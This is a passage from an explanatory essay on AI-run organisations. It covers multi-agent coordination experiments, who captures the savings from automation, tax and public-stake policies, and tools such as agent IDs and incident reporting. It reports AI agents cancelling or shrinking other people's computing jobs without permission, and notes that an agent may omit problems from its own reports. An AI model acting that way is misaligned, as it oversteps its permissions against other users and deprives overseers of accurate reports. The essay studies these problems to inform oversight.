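|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | A lead agent told to create the most value |
| Release queue | 92% | 81% | Knowing the release manager's priorities |
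| Clinic calendar | 84% | 70% | Firmer instructions about urgent patients |

In the fourth setting, the single agent honoured one person's special request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The causes differed. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing once the team grew. In teams of four, 66% of agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 took some action, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while those running on Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so an agent that leaves other people's jobs alone may get less done.

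In the group orders, the special request nearly always reached the agent placing the order, but that agent read it in time in only 47–67% of cases. When Paliskara and his co-authors repeated runs in which Opus 5 had failed, 46% succeeded without any change. The share rose to 73% when the software blocked an agent from ordering until it had read its messages.

With the right instructions, the separate agents in the clinic reached 95% success and beat the single agent, so people don't have to hand everything to one central agent. But somebody has to set the priorities or design the booking system, and that person gains power over everyone whose agent uses it. This is fairly harmless in a clinic, but in an economy that power would belong to a government or the company that owns the platform.

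Agents that reason alike can also waste a resource by all making the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested this with nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs between them. Agents using a Sol model from OpenAI completed an average of 6 jobs. Giving each agent a different number raised the average to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to about 5.1. The numbers made no difference with the model Haiku, which always made the same choice.

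### Who receives the money that used to pay staff

When an organisation stops paying staff, the savings can go to its owner, to the suppliers of models and computing, or to its customers. Suppose a business sells a report for $100, of which $60 pays staff, $30 covers other costs and $10 is profit. Suppose also that agents could do the staff's work for $5 in model fees.

| Situation | Price | Owner's profit | Model supplier receives |
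|---|---|---|---|
| People do the work | $100 | $10 | $0 |
| Agents do it, and rivals can't copy the business | $100 | $65 | $5 |
| Rivals can copy it, and several suppliers compete | $45 | $10 | $5 |
| Rivals can copy it, and one supplier dominates | $100 | $10 | $60 |

The dominant supplier can't charge more than $60, because the business would then go back to employing people. If people could no longer do the work, even that limit would disappear. Open models that anyone can run would keep the fee down, as long as they were nearly as good as the supplier's.

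Most online businesses are easy to copy, so owners may keep less of the savings than people expect. Customers would gain most if AI suppliers also competed. But Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, suspect AI companies are keeping prices low for now to grow. So today's prices may be a poor guide to what a dominant supplier would charge later. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models such a supplier as a monopolist whose pricing affects the whole economy.

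The savings could also go to whoever controls access to customers. Rescheck Desk spent more to win each order than it charged. If a thousand identical businesses bid for ads to reach the same builders, the money that once paid staff could go to the companies selling the ads.

Who benefits depends on who owns the companies that receive the money. Growiec and his co-authors cite estimates of the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. Moving $60 from wages to profits therefore usually moves it from a large group of people to a much smaller one. Lower prices partly make up for this, but only for people who still have an income.

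### Taxing capital, computing or consumption

Most rich countries rely heavily on taxing wages. If a government takes 30% of wages and labour's share of output falls from 60% to 10%, its revenue from wages falls from 18% of output to 3%. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, divide the problem into two stages. In the first, people earn little from work but still do most of the consuming, so governments should mainly tax consumption. Owners then pay tax when they spend their profits, and a consumption tax discourages investment less than a tax on profits does.

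In the second stage, AI systems use a growing share of resources for purposes unrelated to human consumption. A consumption tax would not cover these uses, so governments would have to tax the AI systems' capital. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4%. Suppose the capital is worth $100 trillion and grows by 10% a year before tax. A 4% tax raises $4 trillion in the first year, and the capital still grows by about 6% a year. A 15% tax raises $15 trillion in the first year but shrinks the capital by about 5% a year, so after about twelve years it raises less each year than the 4% tax would.

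A *token tax* is a charge on the small units of text that a language model reads and writes. Korinek and Lockwood support it in the first stage, but only for final use. Someone planning a holiday with a chatbot would pay the tax, but a business using the same model to write an energy-code report would not, because the builder would already pay sales tax on the report. Korinek and Lockwood would wait until the second stage to tax compute itself, because that would make all the work done with it more expensive. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* objects that the case for a compute tax rests on overconfident predictions about decades of technological change, although it accepts that taxes may need to change later.

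Growiec and his co-authors are keener on taxing capital. They expect that once AI can do all essential work, growth will depend on the supply of chips and robots, whose owners will receive nearly all income. They expect software's share to shrink because it can quickly spread to all the available chips, so a token tax would help at first but eventually raise little. They deliberately assume little about how people behave, so their framework can show that a capital tax whose revenue is shared equally would reduce inequality, but not how much investment the tax would discourage, which is Korinek and Lockwood's main worry.

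Any tax on capital also has to deal with owners who move it abroad or hide it. Fagan describes an automated tax-filing service whose owner nobody can trace. It pays no tax, so it can undercut services that do, and it may eventually replace them. A tax meant to share out the profits of AI-run businesses could then favour those hardest to hold responsible.

### Public stakes and cash payments

A government could own part of the companies instead of taxing their profits, or it could give every citizen a stake, which economists call *universal basic capital*. Korinek and Lockwood recommend starting before AI has replaced most work, because nobody knows how profitable it will be. The stakes will pay more if profits soar, without a new law, and little if AI falls short of expectations, though fewer people will then have lost their jobs. Growiec and his co-authors add that citizens must not be able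 to sell their stakes, because people who were struggling to pay rent would sell first and ownership would become concentrated again.

Public stakes in AI companies would have to be very large to replace wages. If the public owned 10% of companies that made $5 trillion a year in profit, and the government paid out that whole share, each of about 265 million American adults would receive less than $1,900 a year. Paying each adult $12,000 a year from the same 10% stake would take profits of almost $32 trillion, about as much as the whole US economy now produces. A government that owned a much larger stake would also lose money whenever it regulated the AI industry strictly.

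Cash payments are simpler and would reach people immediately. According to Growiec and his co-authors, people in trials of a *universal basic income*, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, generally didn't work much less. But $12,000 a year for every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion, roughly a tenth of national output. The effect on inequality also depends on how the payment is funded, since a tax on wages would take much of the money from other workers.

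Growiec and his co-authors expect owners of capital to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than profits. A payment of $12,000 that rose by 2% a year would reach about $21,700 after 30 years, while profits growing by 10% a year would have increased more than 17-fold. Stakes would avoid this gap because they would grow with the companies. But a government could still change the rules or take the stakes away, so neither policy fully removes the dependence on the state that worries Kulveit. A reasonable approach would combine them, with cash for people who lose their jobs soon and stakes built up early for everyone.

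### How the public could keep an overview

An owner may keep track of one business, but the public would need to know how many autonomous organisations there are, who controls them and what goes wrong. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) describes three tools that would help. *Identity binding* links an agent or its actions to a person or company. *Certification* gives some assurance about how the agent behaves. An *agent ID* holds information about one running agent, rather than about the model, which thousands of agents may share.

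A freelance translator could use an agent ID to check that a job offer came from a real company. The ID could be tied to the company's owner without making the owner's name public, and a court could obtain the name if the translator never got paid. This is a good compromise, because a public record of every agent's dealings would reveal a lot about the people who used the agents.

Delegation makes identification harder. Suppose an owner authorises a managing agent, which starts a sub-agent, which hires an agent from another company to send emails. If the last agent sends false invoices, its ID may lead only to the company that rented it out. *AI Identity* (2026) found that no technical standard covers the whole chain of delegation. People who intend to commit fraud also won't volunteer for an ID scheme, so it would work only if banks, web hosts and large platforms refused to deal with unidentified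 agents. But that would give those companies even more power over who can do business.

Company registers mostly record names and addresses. *Beneficial-ownership registers* record the people who ultimately own or control a company. Britain's public register generally lists anyone with more than 25% of the shares or votes, so five friends with 20% each may not appear. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies created in the United States from a new requirement to report their owners to the government. A register of AI-run companies would be most useful if it grouped them by owner, because 200 shops with $50,000 in sales each look unimportant separately but have $10 million in sales together.

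Official statistics could show whether people's influence was shrinking. Kulveit and his co-authors suggest measuring AI's share of national output, the proportion of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. Tax records would be of limited help, because many companies with sales but no payroll are holding companies or one-person firms, and others use freelancers. Statisticians could also ask companies what share of their payments went out without a person's approval. An owner who clicked "approve" on everything would still count as a human decision-maker, so they would also need to check how long the approvals took.

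Some incident reports would have to come from outside the organisations, because an agent may leave a problem out of its own. Payment companies know about disputed charges, email providers know who sends spam, and customers know when they haven't received a refund. Each report should include the model and harness version where possible. If a model update made 200 shops each refuse five valid refunds, no single shop would attract much attention, but a regulator who could sort the 1,000 complaints by model would have a good chance of finding the cause.
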